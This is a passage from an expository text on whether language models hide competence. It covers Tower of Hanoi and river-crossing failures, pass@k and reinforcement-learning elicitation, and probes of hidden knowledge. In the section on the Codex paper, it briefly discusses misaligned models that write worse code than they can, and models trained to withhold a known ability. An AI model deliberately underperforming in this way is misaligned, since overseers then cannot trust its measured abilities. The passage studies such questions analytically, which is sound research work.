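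### Output limits and impossible crossings

Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He argued that the models had lacked the space to write out their answers. He estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, so a list of moves for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens, but a list for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues later removed puzzles with more than 12 discs.

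However, the models were already failing at eight or nine discs. Eight discs need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4% of the allowance. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, but suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. He cites an attempt to repeat the experiment in which a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

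This is a new explanation, since the original one was about a limit that the models had not reached. But it does predict that if a model knows the solution and merely stops writing it out, the moves it has written should be correct. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight discs, and around move 100 with ten. Stopping early may explain some failures, but not answers that contain illegal moves.

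Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, for only a few moves at a time. Each prompt started from the position the model had just reached, so no answer had to be long. They made ten attempts at each size from three discs to ten. Gemini still did worse with more discs and consistently failed from about eight upward. When two copies of the model took turns, the pair began to struggle at four discs, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing.

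Shortening the answers therefore did not have the effect the output explanation predicts. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the models have a real weakness in solving the puzzle. Their experiment doesn't identify that weakness, since one error at any stage still ruined Gemini's attempt.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, instead of listing its 32,767 moves themselves. He reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figure, and says he could not afford enough trials for a reliable result. The standard program is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. A model that writes it shows it can state the method, perhaps from memory, but the computer running the program works out the moves.

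The original study suggests that the models failed because they had trouble carrying out the moves. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. This is compatible with Lawsen's result, because a model may be able to write a correct procedure that it can't follow for hundreds of steps. Lawsen thinks that following the procedure mostly tests typing. Shojaee and colleagues compare using a program to a student using software in an exam on integration. Lewis and Mitchell similarly complain that the code tool does part of the analogy. Whether the models had a hidden competence depends on whether someone claims that they can write the procedure or that they can follow it.

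Shojaee and colleagues got the same result with the checkers puzzle, and they take this as a sign that models have trouble following instructions in general. But the instructions for that puzzle describe a search, in which the solver tries moves and goes back after a dead end. The model still has to find the solution, so its failure is weaker evidence that it can't execute a known procedure.

Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the river crossings were impossible. In this puzzle, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Under these rules, a boat with three seats can take at most five pairs across, but the original experiments included crossings with six or more pairs. The marking program counted every attempt at these as a failure. No model, however capable, could have solved them, so Lawsen was right that these results were worthless as a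 measure of reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger river crossings, which were impossible to solve, from their revised paper. But they point out that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made a mistake by about the fourth crossing. The researchers suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of large river crossings than of the Tower of Hanoi because such crossings are rare on the web.

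### Could small slips cause a collapse?

Another possible explanation is that the models know the method but occasionally make a slip. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a very small error rate would eventually ruin most attempts. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of a flawless run with *N* discs is:

*P* = *p*^(2ᴺ − 1)

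At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of solving the puzzle without an error is 0.88 with seven discs and 0.36 with ten. Lawsen gives a similar calculation for tokens but doubts that it applies, because a model might notice its limits and change its approach. The table compares the results for 99.9% with those for 99.33%, the accuracy per move that would produce DeepSeek-R1's reported score of 18.2% with eight discs.

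| Discs | Moves | Flawless runs at 99.9% per move | Flawless runs at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | Almost none |

An accuracy of 99.9% clearly doesn't fit R1, because R1 would then have solved most puzzles with eight or nine discs. The lower figure fits much better. R1's accuracy collapsed at nine discs, where the formula predicts 3%. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt would fail all 25 attempts about 43% of the time. A steady rate of small slips would therefore produce a sudden collapse, so the collapse doesn't show that R1 lost track of the method at nine discs. The fit only mildly supports this explanation, because the error rate in the second curve was chosen to match the result for eight discs.

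No single error rate per move fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. With ten discs, its first error came around move 100, which suggests a rate of about 1%. At that rate it would solve the five-disc puzzle only 73% of the time, but its accuracy there was nearly perfect. With 12 discs, its first error came before move 50, which suggests a rate above 2%.

A defender might reply that each move gets harder when there are more discs to track. That is plausible, and a tester could check it by showing the model positions from the middle of a game and asking for one move at a time. If the error rate rose with the number of discs, the tester could use it to predict how often the model would complete the whole puzzle. If the model made far more errors in full solutions than this predicted, slips on single moves would not be enough to explain the collapse.

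The formula also depends on errors being independent. If they cluster in certain runs, more runs will be flawless than the formula predicts for the same average error rate. The same is true if a model notices mistakes in its reasoning and corrects them before it answers. A model can also fail without making a mistake partway through. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first move of the standard solution depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even. A model that starts with the wrong move and then follows the method perfectly will make only legal moves but finish with the stack on the wrong peg.

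Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the random choice of tokens was causing slips. They ran R1 at a temperature of zero, so that it always chose the most probable token, and it failed at eight discs, where it had sometimes succeeded with random sampling. They conclude that sampling was not the main cause of the collapse. The result counts against the idea that random choices were spoiling an otherwise perfect solution. But a model at temperature zero should give nearly the same answer each time it is given the same puzzle, so 25 attempts provide little more evidence than one, and a model that succeeds 18% of the time would usually fail a single attempt.

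### When another model succeeds

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got a very different result when they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the river crossings. They used nearly the same prompts as the original study but included only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini had little trouble with a two-seat boat, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for up to three pairs. It also reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with three seats, which have few solutions.

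To solve the crossing with 100 pairs, a solver has to discover only one short routine. Two pairs row over and one pair rows back, repeatedly, with every actor staying with their own agent. Gemini still had to repeat this routine accurately for 197 crossings, almost as many as the 255 moves needed for eight discs, where it failed. The number of moves alone can't explain the difference in results. Keeping track of the discs may be harder than repeating a fixed pattern, or Gemini may understand one puzzle better than the other.

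Gemini's success refutes any claim that reasoning models in general can't solve these crossings. But, as with the retrained image networks, a different system's success doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same ability. If anything, it weakens the excuse that Claude failed because the prompt was unclear, since Gemini succeeded with almost the same prompt.

If a model released in 2026 wrote out all 1,023 moves of the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi without an error, that would be good evidence about the new model, but not about Claude 3.7 Sonnet or R1. To show that those two models had a hidden competence in 2025, someone would have to rerun them without the suspected obstacle.

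## Does prompting or training reveal an ability or supply it?

Suppose someone reran DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi with a better prompt, or after extra training, and it solved the puzzle. The change might have removed an obstacle, or it might have given the model an ability it lacked. A student who solves a problem after hearing "read the question again" probably knew the method already, but one who solves it after an hour's lesson may not have. Most of the help testers give language models falls between these two, and success alone doesn't show whether the help revealed an ability or supplied it.

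### OpenAI's definition of "capable"

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on Python code from the website GitHub. They wanted to know whether Codex wrote faulty code because it could do no better, or whether it could do better but didn't. To decide this, they had to say when a model counts as capable of a task. They gave two sufficient conditions:

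- A tester can get the model to do the task with a prompt, by fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training used, by altering its internal workings directly, or by some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities".
- The model is capable of some other task that it could not do without doing this one.

They then called a model misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can give the preferred output and recognise which one the user wants. Without the capability requirement, every weak model would count as misaligned.

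Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 158 programming problems. Before each problem, they placed three other problems with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. They concluded that Codex could write better code than it did after the buggy solutions, and was therefore misaligned.

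The correct solutions were for different problems and couldn't have contained the answers, so the ability probably came from the model. It is less clear that Codex still had the ability after reading buggy code. Chen and colleagues consider whether such code could disrupt the model so badly that it can't recover, but they think this unlikely because GitHub is full of code with similar mistakes. They also assume that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction, and take this as a sign that it could recognise what the user wanted.

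The definition accepts only techniques that reveal an ability, so it assumes the distinction in dispute and can't settle whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or added one. The limit on data is more useful because a tester can measure it, but "much less" is vague, and a small amount of data can still teach. Two sentences are enough to explain a simple card game to someone who has never heard of it. Chen and colleagues admit in a footnote that the definition has various problems. The definition also lists only ways to show that a model has an ability, so, like the orthodox analysis, it can't be used to show that the ability is missing.

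In an online discussion of the definition, a critic objected to the condition about a second task, because a tester who sees only a model's answers can't know that one task requires another. For example, saying whether the sum of two numbers is even seems to require adding them, but a model only needs to know whether each number is even. A defender agreed that the condition needs some assumptions about what happens inside the model, but thought it might catch abilities that prompting and fine-tuning miss. Part of a model might work something out and use it to plan without being connected to the part that produces text, much as people have knowledge they can't put into words.

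The critic answered that doing arithmetic is different from outputting arithmetic. The definition of misalignment requires that the model could have given the better output, and a hidden calculation doesn't show that it could. The critic also counted failed attempts to elicit an ability through prompting and fine-tuning as some evidence against it, which seems right, although the definition doesn't account for such evidence.

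Fine-tuning also raises the question of which model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and weights, so on their account fine-tuning produces a different model. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, that model's success counts in favour of the original having the ability. This is reasonable if the training added very little, so researchers need to find out how much it added.

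### What a blind guesser can score

Drawing more answers brings in no new information and leaves the weights alone, so it may look like the safest form of help. Researchers usually report the result as pass@k. To estimate it, they draw more than *k* answers, *n* in all, count the correct ones, *c*, and work out how often a random choice of *k* of them would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

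Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If exactly one of 200 answers is correct, a random 100 of them include it half the time, so pass@100 is 50%.

As with coin flips on yes-or-no questions, a guesser's score also rises with more attempts. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who picks one of these 1,000 numbers at random has a pass@1 of 0.1%. With 1,024 attempts at each question, the score becomes:

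pass@1024 = 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%

The guesser appears to solve almost two-thirds of the exam without reading it. A real test set can be even easier to guess. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts, the model they started from reached a pass@k of 100%. They point out that any model with some chance of getting each question right will reach 100% if it has enough attempts.

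A working program is much harder to guess than an AIME answer. Chen and colleagues checked each program with an average of 7.7 tests, and an incorrect program will usually fail at least one. One of their example problems had a success rate of 0.5% per attempt. Random typing would almost never produce a working program, so even this low rate is evidence of some ability, however unreliable. On an AIME question, a 0.5% success rate is only five times the rate from blind guessing.

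Repeated sampling also relies on something outside the model to pick out the right answer. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems when it had 100 attempts at each. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt with the highest average log probability per token, only 44.5% of the choices worked. The higher score depends on tests to identify the working programs, so it overstates what the model can solve alone.

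### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Reasoning models owe much of their success to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at finding solutions it could already produce. They tested models on maths, code and problems with pictures before and after the training, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

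The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On a maths and science test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve almost every problem that its trained counterpart could.

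Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that a base model assigned to solutions written by its trained counterpart. These solutions were about as probable as the more typical of the base model's own, though the comparison used only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that training had made it easier to sample.

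To check whether correct answers were just guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind them on the hardest problems the models solved. A base model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and had written at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. On the 2024 AIME, it had done so for five of six problems, excluding one that was too ambiguous to judge. The results for code were similar, and lucky guesses can hardly explain those. So base models sometimes reason correctly on problems they usually get wrong.

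Whether base models already have the ability depends on how often a model has to succeed. Yue and colleagues admit that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would include a correct solution, but they answer that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible today. Feasibility depends on computing budgets, though, and most people would see an important difference between a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and one that solves it every time. Anyone who claims that the base model "can" solve the problem ought to state the number of attempts and who picks out the correct one.

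Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison fair, and found that the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. Training that stops this could raise scores without adding mathematical ability. If a few worked examples raised a base model's pass@1 nearly as much as the training did, that would support the view that the training mostly revealed an ability the model already had.

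### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k overstates what base models can do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the chain of thought is also correct and complete. There were many thousands of long solutions, too many for people to check, so another language model did most of the checking, judging each solution several times. The researchers examined some of the hardest cases themselves.

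Wen and colleagues compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version trained by reinforcement learning. When only final answers counted, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large for 2025, whose questions came out too late to be in the base model's training data. Wen and colleagues also read many of the base model's correct answers and found that the reasoning behind them was often flawed.

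The gap was much less clear on two easier tests, where the base model soon found correct solutions. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the trained model had practised on maths problems with whole-number answers. Wen and colleagues looked at few models, and the model that did the checking sometimes contradicted itself. Still, their result is a good reason not to infer from pass@k on AIME questions that a base model can already do everything its trained version can.

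They also prove that rewarding correct answers should encourage sound reasoning, assuming that sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. To use invented numbers, suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a problem contain sound reasoning, and that these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the others do so 10% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average score is 0.26. Training makes attempts that score above this average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Attempts with sound reasoning score 0.64 above it on average, and the others 0.16 below, so sound reasoning becomes more common.

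This helps to explain why trained models reason better, but it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues. The argument applies only if the model sometimes reasons soundly before training, because otherwise training has nothing to strengthen. A model that reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts before training and 80% afterwards has become much more reliable at something it could already sometimes do.

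Dragoi and colleagues suggest measuring reliability directly. Their score, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. One model might be right half the time on every problem, while another is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At τ = 0.4 the first model scores 100% and the second 50%, but at τ = 0.6 the first scores zero and the second still scores 50%.

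They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ that gives more weight to low values of τ as *k* grows. At 1,024 attempts, 95% of the weight falls on success rates below about 0.3%, so pass@1024 mostly measures whether a model is ever right rather than how often.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of reinforcement learning, then tested it on five sets of maths problems that differed systematically from the training problems. Before training, the model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After the most successful kind of training, it solved 33.6% and 23.3%. The training clearly made the model more dependable, but a defender of hidden competence can still say that it did so by strengthening an existing ability. The higher scores are compatible with both that view and the view that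 training supplied a new ability.

### Problems that the base model never solves

If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, it should enable a model to solve problems that its base model practically never solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) makes this testable by sorting problems by how often the base model solves them. A problem is out of reach if the base model has at most a 40% chance of solving it in 256 attempts, or about 0.2% per attempt at most. Random guessing among 1,000 possible answers would fall below this threshold. Boundary problems have success rates between 0.2% and 10%. New successes on out-of-reach problems would suggest that training had added something.

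Zhou expects ordinary reinforcement learning to hurt performance mainly on the boundary problems. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and makes eight attempts during a training step, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail. Training then has no correct solution to reinforce. Meanwhile, practice on easier problems keeps changing the weights, and the model may lose the rare solution before training strengthens it.

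To check this, Zhou trained some models to stay close to the base model on problems where the base model had failed all of eight attempts. These models did better than ordinarily trained ones, both with one attempt and with many. In a separate study of 3,000 problems, models lost the ability to solve boundary problems that the base model could solve when they were trained the ordinary way, but kept it with the modified training. This loss is another explanation for why base models overtake trained ones at large *k*, and it doesn't show that training added nothing on other problems.

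Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to teach models to solve problems they fail on every attempt. In each round of training, they picked ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it failed to solve in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, averaged over five models and three maths tests. Reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

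The outside help seems to have supplied an ability, since the models then solved problems they had failed 256 times. Cai and colleagues interpret the result that way, and Yue and colleagues had earlier found that a model trained on many solutions from a stronger model outscored its base model at every number of attempts. But so few worked solutions can hardly contain the methods for all the test problems, which came from a different collection. The teacher was told to reflect on its work, try several approaches and check for coherence, so the examples may have taught the models a way of working that let them use mathematics they already knew.

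Under the Codex paper's definition, success after fine-tuning on so little data could even count as proof that the ability was already latent, although the reinforcement learning that followed used more problems. To test whether the models gained from the style of the hard solutions or from their mathematics, a tester could fine-tune them on solutions written in the same style to problems they already find easy. If pass@256 rose by as much, the gain came from the style. Either way, 256 failures in a row didn't show that a model would need much teaching to succeed.

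Some researchers report gains from reinforcement learning without a teacher. According to Wen and colleagues, AceReason-Nemotron's developers found improvements with up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting gap on a programming test. Another group saw new patterns of reasoning after unusually long training, but also some loss in pass@k. Most of these studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would take a model past its base, so their results don't establish a limit on what the largest developers can achieve.

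### How much information did the training add?

If both teaching and elicitation can raise a score, a measure of how much the model learned might distinguish them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes such a measure, in bits. It is based on a thought experiment in which one person sends another the correct answers to a set of training questions, and both have a copy of the same model. An answer takes fewer bits to send the more probability the model assigns to it. The sender goes through the questions in order, and both copies train on each answer after it is sent, so later answers take fewer bits if the model is learning.

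At the end, the sender works out what it would have cost to send all the answers with the fully trained model. The difference between the two totals is the excess description length:

EDL = Σ −log₂ *p*ᵢ₋₁(*y*ᵢ) − Σ −log₂ *p*ₙ(*y*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the correct answer to question *i*, *p*ᵢ₋₁ is the probability the model assigned to that answer after training on the earlier ones, and *p*ₙ is the probability after training on all *n*. The result measures how much predictive information the model gained from the answers.

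Suppose a model can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones but has not been given the tester's labelling rule, which uses either "1" or "2" for a grammatical sentence. If it learns perfectly, encoding the first of 100 labels takes one bit, and encoding the other 99 takes almost none. The trained model needs almost no bits for all 100, so the excess is about one bit. Now suppose the tester chose the labels by tossing a coin, and the model memorised them. Each label takes one bit to encode before the model has seen it and none afterwards, so the excess is 100 bits. In the first case, training supplied only the choice of numeral.

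A low figure doesn't always mean that the ability was already there, because an easy rule takes few bits to learn even if it is new. For example, a model could quickly learn to answer "1" whenever a sentence ends in a question mark. The paper uses simple artificial examples to find out when the measure indicates elicitation rather than teaching. A comparison with an untrained network would also help. If the untrained network learns the rule from about as few bits, the rule was easy, and the low figure is no evidence of hidden competence.

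A tester can also limit how many of the model's weights change in training. If changing a tiny fraction of them improves performance nearly as much as full training, the rest of the network could probably already do most of the task. But a small change may also be enough to teach the model an easy rule it lacked.

### Giving the same help to another model

Chen and colleagues made a comparison of this kind while deciding how to train Codex. They expected starting from GPT-3, which already had a good command of English, to work better than starting from an untrained network. The models that started from GPT learned faster but ended up no better. They suggest that 159 gigabytes of code was so much training data that the head start made no lasting difference. The training was therefore enough to supply the ability by itself, so Codex's success is not evidence that GPT-3 could already program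 well.

When a model gets only a small amount of help, comparing it with a weaker language model is more informative than comparing it with an untrained network. An untrained network would learn no mathematics from 20 worked solutions, but this shows only that the tested model's original training contributed something, perhaps just a grasp of English and arithmetic. If a long hint raises the weaker model's score as much as the stronger model's, the hint probably contains most of the solution. If only the stronger model improves, the hint depends on something that model already had. Testers could make the same comparison with the worked examples in grammar tests.

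Testing a model on problems unlike those in its training can also show whether the training revealed an ability or supplied it. In another experiment, Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simple equations and polynomial multiplication, then tested it on integrals. A widely used kind of reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per attempt from 49.7% to 59.7%. Equations and polynomials can't have taught it the rules of integration, so it presumably knew them already. The training may have made it more careful, or better at the algebra that integration involves. One of the other training methods lowered accuracy to 44.0%, so practice on related problems doesn't always help.

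Good transfer rules out memorised answers but doesn't always show that an ability was hidden, because a model may apply a newly learned skill to new problems. The integration result is useful because the training problems left out what the test required.

All of these methods are better at confirming an ability than at ruling one out. When a model still fails after help, a tester needs to know how often the same help brings out an ability that a model does have. Researchers can estimate this using models they have trained to withhold a known ability. If the help often fails to bring out the ability in those models, another model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

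Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a similar case by accident, when a trained model stops solving problems that its base model could solve. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its answers were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still did better. The lost solutions may have become too rare for sampling to find, or the reinforcement learning may have erased them. A tester could retrain the model on a few of the lost problems and measure how many of the others it can solve again. If it needs much less training to solve them than an equally strong model needs to learn them for the first time, reinforcement learning probably did not erase the solutions.

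## What a model's internal states can show about its competence

If training has made a correct solution too rare to sample, more attempts won't show whether the model still has it. Researchers can look inside the model instead. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state for every token, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. With an open model, researchers can record and change these hidden states.

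The weakest useful evidence of hidden competence is that someone can decode information, such as the right answer, from the model's hidden states. The evidence is stronger if the model uses that information to produce its output. It is strongest if the correct behaviour appears when researchers isolate the mechanism that should give the right answer, or remove whatever blocks it.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) uses a map of Toronto to distinguish carrying information from using it. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but only the information about the streets helps someone find their way. For Yetman, an internal state represents something if it carries information that the system can use and plays a causal role in behaviour that survives small changes in conditions.

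### Decoding information with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's hidden states. To look for grammatical number, they might record the states for thousands of nouns, label each noun as singular or plural, and train the probe on most of them. If it then labels the remaining nouns correctly, the states carry information about number.

The trouble is that a probe may learn the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, which uses random labels. In a test of parts of speech, for example, the researcher gives every word a random label and keeps it wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between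 the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

In an invented example, a large probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points. The simpler probe gives better evidence about the model, even though it is less accurate on the real labels.

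A control task doesn't show whether a probe detects the right property. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that, from the fourth layer onward, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But when the statements contained a negation, probes from layers 4 to 10 classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Those probes may have detected something like whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, which doesn't change when someone adds "not". Probes from the middle layers were much more accurate on negated statements.

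The task also affects how much a probe's success shows about the model. The question "What is 23 + 34?" contains everything needed to work out the sum, so a powerful enough probe could do the addition itself. A question about who wrote an obscure novel doesn't contain the answer, so if a probe can identify the author of a novel that was not in the probe's training data, and general clues don't give the author away, the information must have come from the model.

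### Facts that a model ranks first but never writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used questions of this second kind to give hidden knowledge an exact definition. They collect many possible answers to a question and pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. A scoring method then gives every answer a number, and the model's knowledge of the fact, by that method, is:

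*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external score.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" by far the highest probability. The researchers paired each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs, and checked how often the correct answer scored higher. Ranking the answers by their probability put only three pairs in the right order. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and ranking by its probability of replying "True", got five right, and a probe trained on the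 model's internal states got all eight.

The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model gave its most probable answer to each question, then 1,000 more by random sampling. If the dataset's correct answer was not among them, the researchers added it. They trained the probe on separate questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model.

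The probe gave a higher average *K* than the best of three external scores for every model and every kind of fact. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model whether an answer was true always worked better than the other two external scores, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Anyone can draw out that part of a model's knowledge with the right question, without access to its internal states.

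On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not written that answer once in 1,000 attempts. Counting only the questions where the model never gave a correct answer in any wording lowers the figure to 7.2%. The model may still be able to produce these answers, since 1,000 attempts would miss an answer with a probability of 0.1% about 37% of the time, but few users would ever see an answer that rare.

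Gekhman and colleagues' result is hard to dismiss because they compared answers to the same question. A probe that only detected easy questions would raise the scores of all the answers to a question together and leave their order unchanged. The probe might have learned which record labels are common, but it also outperformed the external scores on questions about spouses, where the same answer rarely comes up twice. A more serious limitation is that they tried only three external scores, while their definition requires the internal score to beat every possible one. A better way of questioning the model could shrink the gap.

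Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but that would have required the researchers to supply answers the model had failed to write.

### How much was really hidden?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli argued in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026) that most of what probes find is already in the output probabilities. They gave models a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "YES" every time. Yet a probe of its internal states scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than an invalid one 96% of the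 time, even for kinds of argument the probe had not been trained on.

The researchers then measured how far the model's score for "YES" exceeded its score for "NO". This gap was also larger for the valid conclusion 89% of the time, with no probe. But the gap never fell below zero, so the model answered "YES" to everything, much as a general bias towards "yes" spoiled some models' judgments of grammar. Villuri and colleagues chose a new cut-off using some kinds of argument and applied it to others, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by moving the gap towards zero.

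In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe beat the output preference by less than one percentage point. Anyone who compares a probe only with a model's final answers may therefore mistake a badly placed cut-off for hidden knowledge. The same caution applies to *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025), which found that probes picked the right option more often than the models did.

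A bad cut-off can't explain the results for obscure facts, though, because Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, and adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking. The two studies also differ in that a logic problem gives the model all the information it needs, while a question about a little-known author depends on what the model has stored. To find out whether the gap for facts also closes in stronger models, someone would have to repeat the *Inside-Out* experiment with them.

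Another worry is that a probe may detect properties of the question rather than anything the model knows. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question whether a model would answer it correctly. They compared probes using the model's own hidden states with probes using the states of other models reading the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage. This could be because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems.

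On just the questions where the models differed, a model's own states were about 5% better at predicting success on factual questions, but still gave no advantage in maths. The factual result supports the idea that a model has some information about its own memory that an outsider can't get from the question. But a model may be able to predict its success without having the answer, as a student may be able to predict which exam questions she will get wrong without knowing how to answer them.

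In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested stored facts without a probe. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. In 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy.

The first token is also a hint. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess "Paris" after seeing a "P". To allow for this, the researchers compared the correct start with a wrong start that led to the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. They used only questions where the correct start wasn't among the model's own likely choices. Four models continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one on 60% to 67% of these questions, where chance would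 give 50%. So the models had some relevant information, but on a third or more of the questions, they were no more confident after the correct start.

Sok and colleagues also found that letting a model reason before answering, with 16 attempts, corrected most of the errors that the first token had corrected. Gekhman and colleagues had told their models to give only the answer, so some facts that never appeared in 1,000 short answers might appear if the models could reason first. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. By their measure, the strongest models stored more than 95% of the facts in a set taken from Wikipedia, and their errors came mostly from failing to recall stored facts. This evidence comes from the models' answers, so it supports the claim of hidden knowledge without depending on probes.

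### Testing whether the model uses the information

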